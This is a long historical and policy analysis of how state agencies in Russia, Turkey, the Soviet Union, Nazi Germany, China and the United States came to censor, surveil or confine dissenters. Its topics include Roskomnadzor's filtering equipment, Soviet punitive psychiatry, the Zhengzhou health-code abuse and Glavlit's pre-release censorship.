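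The blocklist worked badly against services that could change their internet addresses. In 2018 Roskomnadzor tried to block Telegram, a messaging app that had refused to help the Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic security agency, decrypt messages. Telegram kept switching addresses, so Roskomnadzor banned millions of addresses that belonged to Amazon and other cloud companies. The bans knocked out unrelated services, and Roskomnadzor eventually gave up, as Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) recounts.

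### A filter inside the networks

By then the government was preparing a different method. The "sovereign internet" law of May 2019 was officially meant to keep the Russian part of the internet running if someone cut it off from the rest of the world. It required providers to install equipment that Roskomnadzor supplies and controls, officially called "technical means of countering threats" (TSPU in Russian).

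Everything people send or receive online travels in small packets of data. A TSPU box sits on the provider's line, usually close to the customer, so the packets must pass through it. The box performs deep packet inspection, which means it examines more than each packet's address and can recognise the type of traffic. Encryption hides the text of a web page, but at the start of most encrypted connections the user's device sends the site's name unencrypted. The box compares that name with a central list. If it finds a match, it can break the connection, discard the packets, or slow them so much that the site is useless, and the provider has no control over any of this.

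Roskomnadzor first admitted using the equipment for censorship in March 2021, when it slowed Twitter and complained that the company had not removed posts about drugs, suicide and child sexual abuse. According to *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025), researchers measured the slowdown by replaying recorded traffic between a machine in the United States and eight points in Russia, then sending the same traffic with its contents scrambled. Only the unscrambled version slowed down. A congested line would have slowed both, so the cause was something that recognised the contents. At seven of the eight points, the speed fell to about 130 to 150 kilobits per second, two to three times that of a dial-up modem.

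Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022), in *TSPU*, found a way to estimate the equipment's reach from abroad without asking anyone in Russia to open a banned site. Networks sometimes split a packet into fragments. A TSPU box holds the fragments before forwarding them, but discards them all if it receives more than 45. The researchers sent harmless packets in 45 fragments and in 46. If a device in Russia responded to the first kind but not the second, a TSPU box was probably on the route. Fewer than 1% of devices in an American sample behaved this way. In a smaller Russian sample, the fragment test matched a separate test for TSPU blocking of a banned address about 97% of the time.

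In April 2022 the researchers tested about four million endpoints, meaning open connection points on devices, and 1,013,600 (25%) appeared to be behind a box. These endpoints were in only 650 of nearly 5,000 networks, but those networks tended to be large. The true share was probably higher, since the test missed boxes that handled only outgoing traffic and those installed where Roskomnadzor recommended. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) reports that the agency's head, Andrey Lipov, said in August 2023 that the boxes covered all mobile, broadband and cross-border lines.

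The new equipment, called TSPU, reduced the number of people who had to cooperate to block a site. Under the 2012 law, thousands of companies had to act on each new entry in the register, where anyone could look up a site. With TSPU, Roskomnadzor can block a site that is not in the register and deny having done so. When YouTube slowed down in July 2024, officials mostly blamed Google's ageing equipment. Google said the problem was not on its side, and in August Roskomnadzor reportedly wrote to providers demanding that they stop routing traffic around TSPU. In December the regulator spoke of "taking measures" against YouTube for breaking Russian law and showing disrespect towards Russia.

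Local officials have also used selective blocking for political ends. In January 2024, users in Bashkortostan, a region near the Urals, had trouble reaching WhatsApp and Telegram the night before a court was due to sentence Fail Alsynov, an environmental activist with a large following. Similar disruption lasted five days in Yakutia, in Siberia, while people protested over a local murder, and officials called it "maintenance work". Human Rights Watch documents both cases. The evidence consists of users' reports and the timing, but disruptions coincided with protests in several regions.

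The old licensing powers helped make providers comply. A provider that fails to send its traffic through the equipment can lose its licence, and repeat offenders risk up to three years in prison. In January 2024 the licence fee rose from 7,500 roubles to 1 million (about $11,700). This made entry harder for small providers, whose number and variety had made central control difficult. In early 2026, Mediazona found that courts in Moscow and St Petersburg were fining providers because Roskomnadzor's monitors had opened a blocked site, usually YouTube, through their networks.

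### What the leaks of 2022 revealed

People affected by blocking can at least notice it, but Roskomnadzor kept other work almost entirely secret until two leaks exposed it in 2022.

The first leak came from the Bashkortostan office of Roskomnadzor, Russia's telecom regulator. Meduza's *The hunt for 'antimilitarism'* (2022) reports that since 2020 regional branches had been looking for "hotbeds of tension" and compiling daily reports on "the destabilization of Russian society". Each report began with the number of negative publications about Putin and then covered a fixed list of topics, including opposition activity, living standards and sexual freedom. "Anti-militarism" was on the list by September 2020, well over a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the monitoring did not begin in response to the invasion. The reports went to the Interior Ministry, which runs the police,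 to the Federal Protective Service, which guards the president, and to regional governments. Meduza could not find out who had chosen the topics.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Russia's Internet Censor is Also a Surveillance Machine* summarises a New York Times investigation of the same leak. Roskomnadzor kept dossiers on critics, tried to identify the people behind anonymous accounts, and gave security agencies details of what they did online. In at least one case, a spreadsheet of people's activity led to a second document proposing names for closer surveillance. Some of those people later faced arrest and others left the country. This establishes that the agency passed names on, but not that its reports caused the arrests, since the police had their own sources.

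In November 2022 the Belarusian hacker group Cyberpartisans took about two terabytes of data from the General Radio Frequency Centre. The centre's website still listed its main function as ensuring the proper use of radio frequencies. IStories' *How Roskomnadzor Protects Putin's Power* (2023) found that the centre employed more than 1,000 people and that a monitoring department searched the internet for criticism of Putin, including drawings of him as a crab. Applicants to that department had to track rumours about his health as a test task. Staff also reported small local protests to the presidential administration, including a rally against hospital cuts in Shadrinsk and a picket over the closure of an oceanarium in Murmansk.

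The centre shared its findings through a messaging system that started in late 2019 and had more than 1,000 registered users by August 2021, most of them law enforcement officers. One channel was called "Destabilization Urgent". The documents appear to be genuine. According to The Agency, a Russian investigative outlet, the centre admitted the cyberattack but called the situation "manageable". The two leaks also describe the same monitoring, although different people took them from different offices.

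### From banning sites to approving them

In August 2025 Roskomnadzor began blocking voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, officially to combat phone fraud. By late November it was slowing WhatsApp across the country, and in February 2026 it tightened restrictions on Telegram, which had more than 95 million users, according to OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026). Meanwhile the government promoted Max, a state-backed messenger that many officials reportedly install only on a spare phone. The blocks have not kept everyone out. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) reports that by October WhatsApp's audience on Android phones had begun to grow for the first time since the blocking started.

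The authorities have also shut down mobile internet tens of thousands of times since mid-2025, according to Russian Election Monitor's *Internet Down, Voting On* (2026). They justify the shutdowns as a defence against Ukrainian drones. The drones are real, and border regions have had the most severe restrictions, but shutdowns have also affected Omsk, deep in Siberia, and central Moscow went without mobile internet for nearly three weeks in March 2026. Mediazona notes that drone strikes have continued in southern Russia despite the shutdowns.

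During a shutdown in Russia, phones can still reach the sites on a "whitelist" that the Ministry of Digital Development keeps. The list began with 57 sites in September 2025. By July 2026, only 30.5% of mobile sessions in central Russia and 12% in three border regions were free of restrictions, according to Meduza's *Kommersant* (2026), which relays measurements by the network-monitoring company Vigo. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) describes an emergency measure that now governs everyday connections for tens of millions of people.

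Unlike a blocklist, a whitelist blocks every site that officials have not approved. A place on it is therefore valuable, and the state has begun to attach conditions. Mediazona reports that the FSB told several large banks to install its interception equipment, and that the banks that failed to do so lost their places. In spring 2026 the ministry threatened to remove internet companies from the whitelist if they did not turn away customers using virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a connection comes from and are the main way to get around the filter. By August it was also pursuing whitelisted sites that carried banned content, including advertisements for VPNs, according to Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026).

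Roskomnadzor now also processes applications from individual bloggers. In October 2026 it approved more than 5,000 from bloggers with over 10,000 followers and rejected more than 6,000, according to Москва 24's *Роскомнадзор одобрил более 5 тысяч заявлений блогеров-десятитысячников в октябре* (2026). Some rejections may be for faulty paperwork, so the number alone doesn't measure censorship.

More powers were planned in late 2026, several involving the FSB. One proposal would require providers to connect to the FSB's interception system before they could get a telecom licence, whereas they now need only an agreed plan for the equipment, according to The Moscow Times' *Власти перестанут выдавать лицензии интернет-провайдерам без подключения к системе слежки ФСБ* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Власти задумали ограничить зарубежный интернет-трафик для россиян* (2026) reports another proposal to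 send all traffic from foreign sites through the filtering equipment and cap the amount each user could receive. Draft rules for companies that register Russian web addresses would need FSB approval and could make some blocked sites inaccessible abroad too, according to Meduza's *Russia could soon make some blocked websites disappear worldwide* (2026).

### Turkey's wiretapping office

In 2005 Turkey's parliament created a body, known by its Turkish initials TİB, to centralize lawful wiretapping. Until then the police, the gendarmerie and the intelligence service had each run their own taps. Having a single office check every warrant was a reasonable way to try to reduce abuse.

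Two years later a law on internet crime gave TİB the job of blocking websites. The main reason was again child protection, though the law also covered gambling and insults to the memory of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. TİB could block many foreign sites on its own authority. In 2009 a court ordered it to block a single website accused of insulting Atatürk. TİB replied that the only technical way to do this was to block all of Google Sites, the service that hosted the page. The judges had no technical expertise, and they relied on TİB's account and agreed. Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student who kept his academic work on Google Sites, lost access to his own site. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* that the block had violated his freedom of expression.

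The political use became plain in early 2014. While recordings that appeared to implicate ministers in corruption were circulating online, parliament let TİB order some blocks before going to a judge. In March, shortly before local elections, TİB blocked Twitter and then YouTube. The Constitutional Court overturned both blocks within about two months, after the elections had taken place.

After the failed coup of July 2016, the government abolished TİB by decree, saying that followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, whom it blamed for the coup, had infiltrated the agency. The government transferred TİB's powers to the telecom regulator, BTK, to which TİB had always been formally attached. BTK, which already licensed Turkey's networks, now also ran the wiretaps and the blocking. In April 2017 it blocked Wikipedia, and the block lasted almost three years.

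### Was Roskomnadzor political from the start?

A simpler account of the Russian case is that Roskomnadzor was never a technical agency. In 2007 one of its predecessors warned the newspaper Kommersant not to mention the National Bolshevik Party, a radical opposition group. If Roskomnadzor only extended existing control of the press to the internet, we can learn little from its history about agencies that only test or license equipment. The closer parallel would then be China's internet regulator, which was created to control content.

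Accounts of Roskomnadzor's origins differ. Soldatov and Borogan (2022), in *How the Kremlin Quietly Built Russia's Surveillance State*, say the government created it to make sure telecom companies complied with their licences. Techdirt's *Roskomnadzor Has Become Putin's Personal Powerful Surveillance Network* likewise describes the early agency as an obscure overseer of radio signals, telecoms and the post. The Council on Foreign Relations, by contrast, says the state used the agency to control the media from its creation, including through broadcast licensing.

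The sceptical account is right about part of Roskomnadzor. A press supervisor that warns a newspaper has not been repurposed, because it is doing its stated job, even if that job is illiberal. But the account does not explain how an enterprise for managing radio frequencies came to employ people to look for jokes about the president. Roskomnadzor also did not need its press powers to put equipment inside private networks, because it could do so under telecom law.

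Agencies with no role in supervising the press also became tools of political control. Soldatov and Borogan point to Moscow's Department of Information Technology, whose main task is to introduce new technology in the city administration. It ran the facial recognition cameras that helped to identify anti-war activists in 2022, and later that year it used its database of residents to issue call-up papers. Turkey's TİB did not supervise newspapers either, although it handled wiretapping, which is close to police work. Supervising the press probably helped Roskomnadzor change faster, because it already had staff who judged texts, but the other cases suggest that it could have changed without that role.

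Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959, is a partial counterexample. From 1999 its telecom regulator, the Infocomm Development Authority, dealt mainly with licences, spectrum, competition and government computing. A separate media authority censored the internet by telling providers which sites to block, so the telecom regulator's restraint is evidence of a division of labour, not of government tolerance. The government merged the two agencies in 2016, and since 2019 the merged body has housed the office that administers Singapore's law against online falsehoods.

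### When the reason drops away

Russia and Turkey justified most of these steps on safety grounds, and their reasons were seldom absurd. Child abuse images exist, fraudsters telephone pensioners, and drones hit Russian cities. The 2013 law on unauthorised rallies was an exception, aimed at politics from the outset. The dangers usually remained, but in most cases the use of the tool stopped depending on the danger that had justified it.

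The first version of Russia's February 2026 shutdown law would have let the FSB request that mobile operators cut off service in response to security threats. Between readings, Mediazona reports, parliament changed "requests" to "demands" and deleted the mention of security threats, so only presidential decrees regulate the power.

Blocking systems are also cheap to reuse. The first block requires a law, equipment, staff and a way to make companies comply, and a popular cause helps get these approved. Adding another site afterwards costs almost nothing, and few people notice. Russian officials installed the TSPU equipment to protect the country from isolation, but Human Rights Watch found that software used in it could already restrict users to whitelisted sites, a function that could be used to isolate the country. Experts said at the time that the authorities were not yet using it.

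Child protection, the reason for the first blocklist, has returned as a reason for regulation. According to Герцен's *Роскомнадзор опроверг инициативу о запрете интернета детям до 14 лет*, Roskomnadzor sent parliament a bill in October 2026 that would make social networks identify children, but denied that it wanted to ban under-14s from the internet. To identify children, a network would have to check adults as well.

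## How have health agencies been used against dissenters?

Most countries let health officials restrict people who have committed no crime. A patient with psychosis may be dangerous and an infected traveller may start an outbreak, so officials often act quickly on an expert's judgement, without the proof a criminal court would require. The Soviet state used this authority to confine its critics, and officials in Zhengzhou used it to stop a protest. Nazi Germany used it on people the government considered hereditarily unfit. Few of these people were dissenters, but the German case shows how a government can repurpose a whole network of local health offices.

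### A diagnosis that fitted dissent

Schizophrenia usually involves hallucinations, delusions or badly disordered thinking. Andrei Snezhnevsky, whose Moscow school dominated Soviet psychiatry from about 1950, taught that a person could also have it for years with only mild symptoms. Someone with this "sluggish schizophrenia" might hold a job and seem normal to almost everyone. *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR* (van Voren, 2011) lists "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance" among the possible symptoms.

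Marat Vartanyan, a leading figure in Soviet psychiatry, told a newspaper in 1987 that such a patient could seem healthy, and even cleverer than the person he was talking to, until someone mentioned his favourite subject. On that account, a calm and lucid dissident could be as ill as a raving one, so it is hard to think of any behaviour that would have counted against the diagnosis.

Moscow researchers were studying "mild" schizophrenia by 1924, as *"Early Psychosis" as a mirror of biologist controversies* recounts, so Snezhnevsky's school did not invent the idea to lock up dissidents. The researchers took it from the Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler, who had described a latent form of the illness. But the Moscow school stretched the category much further than others. In a World Health Organization study, a computer program applied the same rules to patients from several countries, and it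 reclassified Moscow's schizophrenia cases as non-psychotic far more often than cases from anywhere else. Harold Merskey and Bronislava Shafran read 64 Soviet journal articles on schizophrenia from 1978 and 1983 and concluded that psychiatrists elsewhere would probably have diagnosed many of the conditions as depression, anxiety or personality disorders. Most people who received the label were therefore ordinary patients, and the security services used a category that was already too wide.

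### From a political charge to a locked ward

Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR* describes how Soviet dissidents were usually committed to psychiatric hospitals. The police arrested a dissident for "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda" or for slandering the state. Investigators then ordered a psychiatric examination, usually at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, the country's main centre of forensic psychiatry, which advised courts on whether defendants were responsible for their acts. The institute's Fourth Department, under Daniil Lunts, handled the political cases. If the experts found the defendant ill, a court held a perfunctory hearing in his absence and committed him indefinitely to a special psychiatric hospital, which belonged to the Interior Ministry rather than the health service. In 1989, patients told American psychiatrists that the commissions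 reviewing their cases usually spent less than ten minutes on each.

Defendants had some rights on paper, such as proposing their own experts, but a prisoner in isolation had no way to find any. A favourable opinion didn't settle the matter either. After the authorities arrested General Pyotr Grigorenko in Tashkent, a psychiatrist there, Professor Detengov, examined him and declared him sane. The authorities then flew him to Moscow, where the Serbsky Institute declared him ill, and he spent 1970 to 1973 in a special hospital. By custom, clinics had to accept a diagnosis from a higher institution, and no institution ranked above those in Moscow.

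The Soviet government confined some dissenters in psychiatric hospitals even though it had labour camps. A US official, Charles Fairbanks, told Congress in 1983 that hospitals let the government avoid normal trials and fixed sentences and dismiss its critics as mad (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Abuse of Psychiatry in the Soviet Union*, 1984). Avoiding normal trials may have been only a small advantage, because regimes that abused psychiatry often went through the same legal procedures as in an ordinary prosecution (van Voren, *Ending political abuse of psychiatry*, 2016).

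Anatoly Koryagin, a Soviet psychiatrist who was imprisoned for investigating the political abuse of psychiatry, examined seventeen victims or likely victims. People charged with slandering the state usually spent about three years in hospital, and those charged with agitation spent seven or more, which matched the maximum prison terms for the two offences. The sample is small, but the length of an illness would not normally depend on the criminal charge, so the pattern suggests that the hospital stays served as prison sentences. The state benefited mainly from the diagnosis, which let it dismiss dissenters' arguments as madness instead of answering them.

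The treatment could also be a punishment. Staff injected some patients with sulfazine, a drug that caused severe pain and a fever that could incapacitate a person for three days. One doctor told the American visitors that she had given a patient an extra antipsychotic injection for singing in the shower.

Local officials also used ordinary mental hospitals, which required less paperwork. In 1971 the director of the hospital in Tomsk told his staff to expect many patients with "paranoid schizophrenia" between 4 and 7 November, around the anniversary of the revolution, and to admit them all. Before the 1980 Moscow Olympics, the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, reported that police and health authorities were putting aggressive mentally ill people in "preventive isolation". In both cases officials timed the confinements around political events, though some of the people confined may have been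 dangerous.

### Counting the victims

The available figures differ widely, partly because they measure different things. F. V. Kondratiev, an associate of the Serbsky Institute, found that its Fourth Department received 370 people on the two main political charges between 1961 and 1996. He admitted that the true number might be higher, because prosecutors charged some dissidents with other offences, such as hooliganism. According to Human Rights Watch, 200 to 300 known political prisoners were in psychiatric detention at any one time before 1986. Campaigners abroad collected more than a thousand names, with details such as birth dates and hospitals, and van Voren concludes that the total ran into the thousands. He also describes a larger group of people who spent shorter periods in hospital after complaining about local officials. The size of this group is unknown because nobody abroad recorded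 their names.

The KGB's own figures suggest that diagnosing dissenters as mentally ill was routine. In 1976 the KGB told its East German counterpart that the Soviet authorities had arrested 124 people for the two political offences in 1973 and 89 in 1974, and that half of them were mentally ill. This assumes that the KGB based that proportion on psychiatrists' findings.

### The American examinations of 1989

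For two decades Soviet officials denied the charges and refused to let foreign psychiatrists examine the patients. In early 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev, they agreed to a visit by a 26-person US delegation that included 14 psychiatrists. According to *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights*, the delegation chose whom to interview and, only a week before arriving, which four hospitals to inspect. The short notice left Soviet officials little time to stage what the visitors would see.

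The delegation had sent a list of 37 patients months ahead. Seventeen of them were free by the time the delegation arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say*. The team interviewed 27 people, 15 in hospital and 12 recently released. Soviet doctors had diagnosed 24 of them with schizophrenia or another psychosis.

Of the 15 patients still in hospital, the Americans found nine with severe psychotic disorders and five with no mental disorder, though Human Rights Watch counts six with none. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Have Been Cut, Team Says*, the delegation concluded that 11 of the 12 former patients had been in hospital for essentially political reasons, such as handing out banned literature. William Carpenter, one of four people who interviewed former patients, recalled in Psychiatric News' *'Hyperdiagnosis'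 Found Pervasive* that his group did not think any of them had schizophrenia or a psychotic illness.

The way patients were selected probably explains much of the difference between the two groups. Soviet officials had a reason to release the most embarrassing cases before the Americans came, which would have left sicker people on the wards. The list also included names that the US State Department had added and the American Psychiatric Association had not verified, and most of the nine psychotic patients were among them. The figures don't give a rate for Soviet patients in general, because the delegation looked for suspected political cases.

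The Soviet government replied that the Americans had accepted every patient's story at face value. Interviews do depend on what patients choose to say, but some patients said that staff had threatened to punish them if they criticised the hospitals, which would have made their accounts too mild. The releases are also hard to explain medically, because so many long-term patients are unlikely to have recovered in the few months after a foreign government asked to see them.

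The practice continued even while the delegation was in the country. Reddaway (1989), in *The current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses*, describes the case of Yu. I. Sobolev, a former timber-yard director who had voiced "undesirable ideas" at an election meeting that spring. A district party secretary telephoned a deputy police chief, who telephoned a psychiatrist. The psychiatrist signed an order to commit Sobolev without ever having seen him, but the hospital found Sobolev normal.

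### What foreign pressure achieved

Western psychiatrists began to discuss the abuse seriously in 1971, after the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled out copies of forensic reports on well-known prisoners. The World Psychiatric Association (WPA), a federation of national societies, met in Mexico City that year but took no position because its members wanted more documents. It condemned the Soviet Union at its next congress, in Hawaii in 1977. A Soviet health ministry report, reproduced in the Bukovsky Archive's *World Psychiatric Congress* (2017), shows that the ministry had prepared counter-arguments and sent psychiatrists to four allied countries to agree on a common position. In 1983 the Soviet society left the WPA rather than face likely expulsion.

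The World Psychiatric Association readmitted the Soviet psychiatric society in October 1989, by 291 votes to 45, on condition that it accept an inspection within a year. The Soviet delegation first had to concede that political conditions had "created an environment in which psychiatric abuse occurred". A diplomat from the Foreign Ministry negotiated this wording with Western doctors while the Soviet psychiatrists were out of the room. Human Rights Watch objected that the statement named nobody responsible.

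Van Voren, who campaigned against the abuse, believes that international embarrassment did much to end it. The timing only partly supports him, because the hospitals kept taking dissidents for more than a decade after the vote in Hawaii. Most of the releases came once Gorbachev's Foreign Ministry wanted a better human rights record, and even then the psychiatric leaders resisted. Outside pressure probably mattered because it gave reformers in the government a practical reason to act. Without it, officials could ignore a true finding. In the 1950s, the party's Central Committee set up a commission after complaints from Sergei Pisarev, a former patient. The commission confirmed the political abuse, but its report ended up in a desk drawer.

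### Did the doctors believe it?

Van Voren thinks that the leaders of Soviet psychiatry knew what they were doing and that most ordinary psychiatrists did not. Yakov Landau of the Serbsky Institute more or less admitted this about the leaders on Polish television in 2001, when he said of the KGB, "we knew what they expected". Snezhnevsky took part in examining some dissidents. Two psychiatrists from his research centre later described him, in an unpublished manuscript, as a talented scientist who put the authorities' demands ahead of the truth.

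The best evidence for sincere belief comes from Ada Korotenko, a Ukrainian psychiatrist who helped to examine sixty former victims in the mid-1990s. She found the names of colleagues and friends under the original diagnoses, and realised that she could have made the same diagnoses herself. Soviet psychiatrists had little access to foreign journals, and someone who gave up career and family for a hopeless cause looked strange to people who had learned to keep quiet. But doctors have a motive to say afterwards that they believed their diagnoses, so their recollections probably overstate how many did. Others may have avoided thinking about whether the diagnoses were right. The psychiatrist who committed Sobolev asked, "What's one to do, if one's given an order?" Reddaway's answer was that many colleagues in the same position had found quiet ways to avoid carrying out such orders.

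Experts' errors are harder to expose when the experts sincerely believe them. If all the doctors had known their findings were wrong, the state would have needed a steady supply of people willing to lie, and one of them might have admitted it. A doctor who believes a wrong finding will defend it and has nothing to confess. Asking more experts does not help if they all learned from the same teachers, because a thousand Soviet psychiatrists who agreed about a patient were in effect giving one opinion. Comparison with standards from outside the Soviet school exposed the error, as in the World Health Organization's study and the American interviews.

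Carpenter argues that the peculiar diagnosis of sluggish schizophrenia hardly mattered, since a repressive state could have misused any diagnostic manual, including the American one. That is probably true of a state with enough doctors willing to lie, but the diagnosis also let the state use doctors who would not knowingly have given a false one.

### The German health offices after 1934

German doctors called for the state to control heredity long before Hitler took power. Two of them, Alfred Ploetz and Wilhelm Schallmayer, founded the movement for "racial hygiene" around 1890, and in 1932 officials drafted a plan for sterilising people with hereditary diseases. On 14 July 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law that let courts order compulsory sterilisation for people with any of eight conditions. According to *A short history of neuropediatrics in Germany between 1850 and 1950*, these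 included schizophrenia, epilepsy, deafness and congenital feeble-mindedness, and the law separately covered severe alcoholism. Ernst Rüdin, a leading psychiatrist, co-wrote the official guide to applying the law.

The government then needed an organisation to find these people. Until then, many towns had run their own clinics for infants, tuberculosis patients and others, while state doctors dealt with epidemics and legal medicine. A law of July 1934 merged these services into local health offices under state control, each headed by an official doctor. Germany had 740 of these offices within a year, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*. Much of this reform was reasonable, and the offices continued to screen for tuberculosis and venereal disease. But the law also made them responsible for "hereditary and racial care".

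Doctors, midwives and heads of institutions had to notify the official doctor of anyone who might fall under the sterilisation law, and cases usually began with such a report. The official doctor investigated, often using welfare and school records, and could then apply to a hereditary health court. The court consisted of a judge and two doctors, one of whom normally came from the public health service. The service therefore identified the person, prepared the evidence and helped to decide the case.

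In 1934 the courts received about 84,500 applications. They decided some 64,500 that year and ordered sterilisation in about 56,000, or 87%. The historian Gisela Bock estimates that about 400,000 people had been sterilised by 1945, and several thousand died from the operation. The diagnosis in roughly half of the cases was feeble-mindedness. Doctors tested for it partly with school questions, such as who Bismarck was, and could hold a disorderly life against someone who answered well. As with the Dutch population register, people had given much of the information in the case files for different reasons.

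The courts went further than the law required. From 1935, couples could be required to get a health office certificate before marrying. *A Link Between Eugenics and Law* reports that judges in Frankfurt had issued 124 "final" refusals by the end of 1942, although neither the marriage law nor its official commentary provided for them. The judges did not need orders, because the commentary made the government's wishes clear.

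Several American states already practised compulsory sterilisation in 1932, when German planners drew on an American book for their own programme. The German programme was much larger, partly because an office in every district looked for cases and partly because few doctors objected. Almost half of Germany's doctors joined the Nazi party. The government had also dismissed Jewish doctors from public service in 1933, which removed many of the people most likely to resist. *Six Values Never to Silence* describes how the remaining doctors learned to see the nation as their patient. Doctors who thought this way could believe it was their duty to sterilise a healthy young woman.

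### A red code without a doctor

China's health code app gave each resident a colour based on their tests, contacts and recent travel, without a doctor assessing them. At stations, shops and offices, residents scanned a printed venue code and could enter if their own code was green.

Customers of the four rural banks in Henan planned to gather in Zhengzhou on 13 June 2022. Some arrived with green health codes that turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station (Luo, 2022). Of the 1,317 people affected, 446 were in the city. The other 871 got red codes after scanning a Zhengzhou venue code that someone else had sent them, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*. Scanning the code remotely could not have exposed them to the virus at the venue.

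At first, local staff blamed database errors, and the city's hotline said that the red codes had not come from the city. But depositors complained online and to journalists, and the city's discipline inspectors opened an investigation on 17 June. Five days later, they announced that Feng Xianbin, a senior official on the party committee that oversees the police and courts, had made the decision with Zhang Linlin, the head of the city's Communist Youth League. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* notes that both held high posts in the city's COVID-19 command. Feng and Zhang had three others carry out the decision: an official responsible for "stability maintenance", an official from the health code department and a manager at a data company.

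Feng lost his posts, Zhang was demoted, and the other three received demerits. None of the five is known to have been criminally charged. The central authorities disowned the affair. A National Health Commission official said that nobody may change a person's code for reasons unrelated to the epidemic, and Global Times, a party newspaper, wrote that the five had severely damaged the rules.

The investigation quickly named the people responsible, but Sixth Tone reported that depositors' codes were still turning red the next month. At least one person had complained earlier. In November 2021, the human rights lawyer Xie Yang said that his code had turned red as he was about to fly to Shanghai to visit the mother of a jailed journalist. His complaint involved only one person, and no comparable investigation followed.

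### Who could have refused?

All three governments could act against people without ordinary proof. Dismissing an agency's experts, as the US government has recently done at its health agencies, does not by itself create such a power. Adding a court is not enough to contain it. In Germany, people facing sterilisation had a hearing and a right of appeal, but the question was medical and doctors held two of the court's three seats.

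How soon the abuse was exposed depended a good deal on whether outsiders could check the official finding. A negative test or a train ticket could show that a red code was wrong. Outsiders had no comparable way to disprove a diagnosis of sluggish schizophrenia or most diagnoses of supposed hereditary feeble-mindedness. The abuse in Zhengzhou was also easier to expose because the order came from two city officials, whom Beijing could easily punish. If the order had come from Beijing, the same evidence might have achieved nothing.

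The cases differed most in the role doctors played. German doctors largely shared the government's aim, while Soviet psychiatrists believed the diagnoses, followed orders or ignored the abuse. But the Soviet state still needed a psychiatrist's signature, and when Detengov refused to declare General Grigorenko ill, it had to take Grigorenko to Moscow to find a psychiatrist who would. In Zhengzhou, no doctor had to examine anyone or sign anything.

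## What happens when an agency must approve content before release?

For almost seventy years, the Soviet Union reviewed nearly everything printed in the country before its release, and China now reviews AI services in a similar way. Roskomnadzor, Russia's telecom regulator, instead mostly blocks sites that are already public.

### Glavlit

The Soviet government set up Glavlit, its central censorship office, on 6 June 1922. *The history of Soviet censorship* (1970), an article in the underground dissident bulletin *A Chronicle of Current Events*, points out that the 1917 Decree on the Press had already introduced censorship in practice. Glavlit's founding decree banned works that agitated against Soviet rule, revealed military secrets, stirred up the public with false information, inflamed nationalist or religious fanaticism, or were pornographic. It exempted the Communist Party's own press.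 Glavlit was therefore political from the start, so its history shows how a body with pre-release review works, but not how a neutral agency becomes a censor.

The Soviet censorship agency's official name at first referred to literature, but by 1970 it mentioned only the safeguarding of state and military secrets in the press. The agency did protect such secrets, and most states try to keep some military information out of print. But Soviet officials also treated harvests, inflation and the incidence of disease as secrets. *The materiality of secrets* also lists accidents, details on maps and the size of the prison system.

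Under the rules in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Last Published Statute on Censorship*, Glavlit drew up lists of forbidden information with the relevant government departments, and a separate list of banned works. Censors nicknamed the volume of forbidden information "the Talmud". It was secret, so writers could not check in advance what it prohibited.

In the later Soviet decades, an author worked with an editor at a state publishing house, who asked for changes and had the text set in type. For technical subjects, the author also needed a certificate from experts that the text contained no secrets. The editor sent the proofs to a Glavlit censor, who often had a room in the same building. If the censor approved the proofs, he or she stamped them. The printers could not start without the stamp, and they printed the censor's code number in the book. Glavlit then checked the first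 copies before the rest could be sold. Authors normally did not meet the censor, and editors presented the censor's demands as their own advice.

Editors had good reason to make cuts before the censor saw the text. An editor could be reprimanded or fired if the censor found something forbidden, but ran little risk by cutting too much. Writers learned from their editors what to leave out. By the time a manuscript reached Glavlit, the censor might find little to object to, so counting the works Glavlit refused would greatly understate its effect.

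Party leaders could overrule Glavlit, the Soviet censorship agency. *The materiality of secrets* cites the historian Tatiana Goriaeva, who describes Soviet censorship as a triangle made up of Glavlit, the KGB and the party. In 1962 Alexander Tvardovsky, the editor of the magazine *Novy Mir*, wanted to publish Alexander Solzhenitsyn's labour-camp story *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*. He got the manuscript to Nikita Khrushchev through an aide, the party's ruling Presidium approved it, and Glavlit allowed its publication.

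### The US Post Office and *The Masses*

The US Post Office, by contrast, began as a mail carrier, and Congress later gave it power over content to protect morals. The Comstock Act of 1873 banned obscene material and information about contraception and abortion from the mail. An 1879 law gave newspapers and magazines a cheap second-class rate if they came out at regular intervals, a technical condition that helped separate real periodicals from advertising circulars.

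Congress passed the Espionage Act in June 1917, two months after the United States entered the First World War. The Act gave postal officials a political power by barring from the mail anything that urged treason or forcible resistance to the law, or that broke the Act's rules against obstructing recruitment and causing insubordination. A day after President Woodrow Wilson signed it, Postmaster General Albert Burleson told local postmasters to watch for a much wider category of publications than the Act covered, those that might "embarrass or hamper" the government in conducting the war.

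In July the New York postmaster refused to carry the August issue of *The Masses*, a socialist magazine. The publisher offered to remove whatever was objectionable, but the Post Office would not say what that was. The government first specified its objections in court, where it pointed to four cartoons and four pieces of writing, including a poem praising two jailed opponents of conscription. Judge Learned Hand found that none of them urged readers to break the law, and he ordered the Post Office to carry the issue. Another judge suspended the order within days. In November an appeals court reversed Hand's order, holding that the postmaster general's judgement should stand unless it was clearly wrong.

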